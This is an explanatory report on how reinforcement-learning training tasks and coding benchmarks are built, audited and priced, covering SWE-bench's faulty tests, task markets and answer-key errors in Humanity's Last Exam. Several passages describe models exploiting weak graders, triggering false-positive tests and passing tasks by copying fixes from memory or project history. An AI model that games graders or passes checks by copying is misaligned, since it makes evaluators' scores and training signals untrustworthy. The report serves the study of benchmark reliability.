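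| Stage | All 12 projects | Django | Flask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | 16,914 | 2,434 |
| Accepted, linked to an issue, with changed tests | 11,407 | 2,880 | 107 |
| Usable tasks | 2,294 | 850 | 11 |

About 2.5% of the pull requests became tasks, and 37% of those came from Django. Jimenez and colleagues also collected 19,000 examples from 37 other projects without requiring tests. A model can learn from these by imitating the human fixes, but they cannot be used for RLVR because no program can check the model's own attempts.

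Automation has increased the number of tasks more than the share of pull requests that become usable tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) has a language model write the installation instructions for each task, which Jimenez and colleagues wrote by hand. It started from about 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, or 4.7%, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They also describe SWE-smith, which plants bugs in working code and keeps each one that makes an existing test fail. This method doesn't need an old issue or an old version of the software, though real bugs are presumably more representative of what programmers face.

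### Tests that reject good work

A task that runs can still be unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any task that drew a serious objection from even one reviewer, which eliminated 68.3% of them. It then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could.

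In one rejected task, the issue describes a function that ignores an option called "copy". The tests require the function to give a warning in the exact words that the project's developers chose in a later discussion. The model never sees that discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

The removal rule was strict on purpose. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks, together they discard 27% of the sound ones. The rule still let many faulty tasks through. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

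| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | False negative |
| Tests demand features that the description omits | 18.8% | False negative |
| Other | 5.1% | Not specified |

In an example of the first fault, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks. In an example of the second fault, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the description covers only one.

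The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is a minimum, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those reliably, so they should contain far fewer false negatives. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. On one, its reasoning mentioned the version of Django that introduced a parameter the tests required but the task description left out. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including OpenAI itself, to reproduce details of the original fixes from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that others do the same.

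The same faults would affect training differently. If the tests require a name that can't be guessed, every rollout fails and the developer wastes only compute, but if the model has partly memorized the name, some rollouts pass and training reinforces the memorization.

### Tests that accept bad work

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, so its audit was poorly suited to finding tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. *UTBoost* (2025) searched for those by generating extra tests, and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Models had submitted 584 solutions that passed the original tests on these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. Drawing on this work, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that a model can pass 5.3% of Verified tasks without fixing the issue.

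*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why wrong solutions pass. Some tests never run the part of the code that needed fixing, and others run it but don't check a deeper requirement. To find the second kind, the method generates plausible wrong solutions that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them.

False positives therefore seem to be rarer than false negatives in this benchmark. That is only mildly reassuring for training, because in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, false positives that a model could learn to trigger did the most damage, even when they were uncommon at first.

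OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review led by AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. They differed most over tests that check too little and so let wrong solutions pass. The agents found this problem in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as posed.

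If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model scores 80.3%, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses and copying could each account for some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took the fix from the project's recorded history.

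### Tasks made to order

Laboratories also buy unpublished tasks. Sellers usually supply an *environment*, such as a working copy of a website or an office program, with tasks to carry out in it and a grader for each. Barber and Denain collected prices in their interviews, and Kourabi and Patel give the figure for ordinary websites.

| Item | Typical price |
| --- | --- |
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
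| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

A copied website can support hundreds of tasks, so it may add only about $100 to the cost of each. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, which is roughly what the seller would earn by supplying four or five laboratories.

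Quality control limits supply more than finding experts does. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher at a newer laboratory worried about telling whether contractors were just using language models. Graders also need many rounds of revision before models stop exploiting them. Another researcher complained of sellers who use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

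Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese market, describes cruder problems. In its account, an order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) passes through layers of subcontractors until the people doing the work get 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the delivery is carefully made and the rest is padding. Large buyers have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and permanently dropping suppliers whose data doesn't help. This works on padding, but because it tests a whole delivery at once, a few tasks with exploitable graders could easily get through.

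### Who buys and how much they spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling them, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. They believed Anthropic was working with more than a dozen of them. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins.

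The largest sums go to companies that organise experts. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. The Information took these figures from a financial document, according to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. The $614 million includes evaluation and other data work, so it overstates spending on training tasks.

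Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. As EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out, this covers labelling of all kinds, and Forbes gave no separate figure for environments. The estimate is second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

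Other evidence fits it only loosely. Huxiu puts China's whole budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million, although it may define the category more narrowly. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, which can't have been more than about $12 million. A smaller firm, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from them. According to bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited several Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and got the impression that they would rather build such data than buy it. They may do both, buying labelling and building environments.

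### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that laboratories should pay much more for each task. They work at Mechanize, a startup that sells software-engineering tasks to laboratories, so they would benefit if buyers agreed. Their argument rests on what it costs to use a task:

500,000 tokens per rollout × $15 per million tokens = $7.50

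$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 uses of the task = $2,400

The $15 was the public price of output from Grok 4, a leading model at the time. The 500,000 tokens were a projection for a year later. With the 100,000 tokens they considered typical in August 2025, the total is $480. Even then, they advised against spending much less than $500 on a task.

The case for expensive tasks gets stronger as training uses more computing. If training on a task uses $2,400 of computing, a $100 task costs $2,500 to buy and use, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The expensive task is the better buy if the model learns more than 1.76 times as much from it. With only $50 of computing, the totals would be $150 and $2,050, and the model would have to learn almost 14 times as much from the expensive task.

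The $2,400 estimate is less certain. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 rollouts from DeepSeek-R1's training, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128 rollouts, so 64 isn't unreasonable for hard tasks. The token price also includes the seller's profit, so it is the right measure only if the laboratory could have sold the same computing power.

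A bigger gap in the argument is that a laboratory can find out that a task is poor without spending $2,400. Eight trial rollouts would cost $60 at the same prices and expose many tasks that are too easy or broken. They wouldn't reliably expose a grader that the model can learn to cheat, so careful human work seems most valuable for that problem.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task. The prices available for 2026 are mostly lower. Barber and Denain's range, from early in the year, has a maximum of $2,000 for ordinary tasks. In November, Huxiu reported prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for an item of data based on real users' behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complex work scenario involving several tools. Neither source covers prices paid by the leading US laboratories by the autumn, so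 the forecast may have been right for their most demanding tasks. It looks too high for the market as a whole.

They also expected laboratories to move from generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts. Huxiu reports that Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time, which is some evidence of a move away from contractors. But Mercor grew very fast with contractors, and DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel.

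Generated tasks have also done better than the argument implies. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, problems that other models generated to suit gpt-oss-120b improved its maths far more than GooseReason's mass-produced questions did. This supports the claim that quality matters more than quantity, but here the quality came from computing and careful selection, with little human labour. Maths is a favourable case, however, because answers are easy to compare, while building a copy of a hospital's record system takes someone who knows how hospitals work.

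The best evidence for expert-made tasks comes from Mercor, a company that sells them. EconoTimes reports that Mercor trained a large Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, and the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Testing Erdil and colleagues' claim would require spending the same amount on generated tasks and comparing the results.

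### Wrong answers from real experts

Expert-written questions can have wrong answers even when the writers are well paid. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a test of difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

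Leading models tried each question first, and only questions the models failed to answer correctly went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. About 70,000 submissions yielded some 13,000 questions for review, and the final public set has 2,500. The reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the stored answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which typically last about a thousandth of a second, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. The exam's organisers also reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of expert disagreement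 at about 18%.

The screen probably raised the error rate. A model that answers correctly appears to fail if the answer key is wrong, so nearly every question with a wrong key passes. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys, that would be 3,500 questions, or 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. Any developer who selects training tasks because strong models fail them faces the same problem, and reviewers then have to find errors in the questions that are hardest to check.

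When the exam appeared, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Later models score far higher, so even questions that took experts this much effort are quickly becoming easier for models.

### No public stock of tasks

Researchers outside the large companies can't buy on this scale, and they have no free substitute. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) contrasts this with the text used in the first stage of training, which people wrote for their own reasons. The non-profit Common Crawl has archived about 10 petabytes of that text for anyone to use. For a training task, someone also has to preserve the setting in which the work happens, the goal, the tools and a way to grade the result, and most work leaves no such record. Software is the main exception, but even there Hall compares making tasks to manufacturing, because the missing pieces may never have been written down.

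SWE-rebench has 21,336 public software tasks, not far short of the 24,667 that DeepSeek used for V3.2. Their quality is harder to judge. If reviewers rejected the same share as they did for SWE-bench Verified, fewer than 7,000 would be left, although that review was deliberately harsh. The startup Prime Intellect runs a public hub for many kinds of environments, but most sellers keep theirs private and supply them to laboratories under exclusive contracts.

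Paying for a public stock of tasks would be expensive. Once a task is free to everyone, its maker can't sell it again, so the fair price is probably closer to that of an exclusive sale. If the usual $200 to $2,000 per task is for non-exclusive sales, 10,000 public tasks at exclusive prices would cost between $8 million and $100 million. They would also need replacing, because published tasks and their solutions end up in the text that later models train on, as SWE-bench's did.
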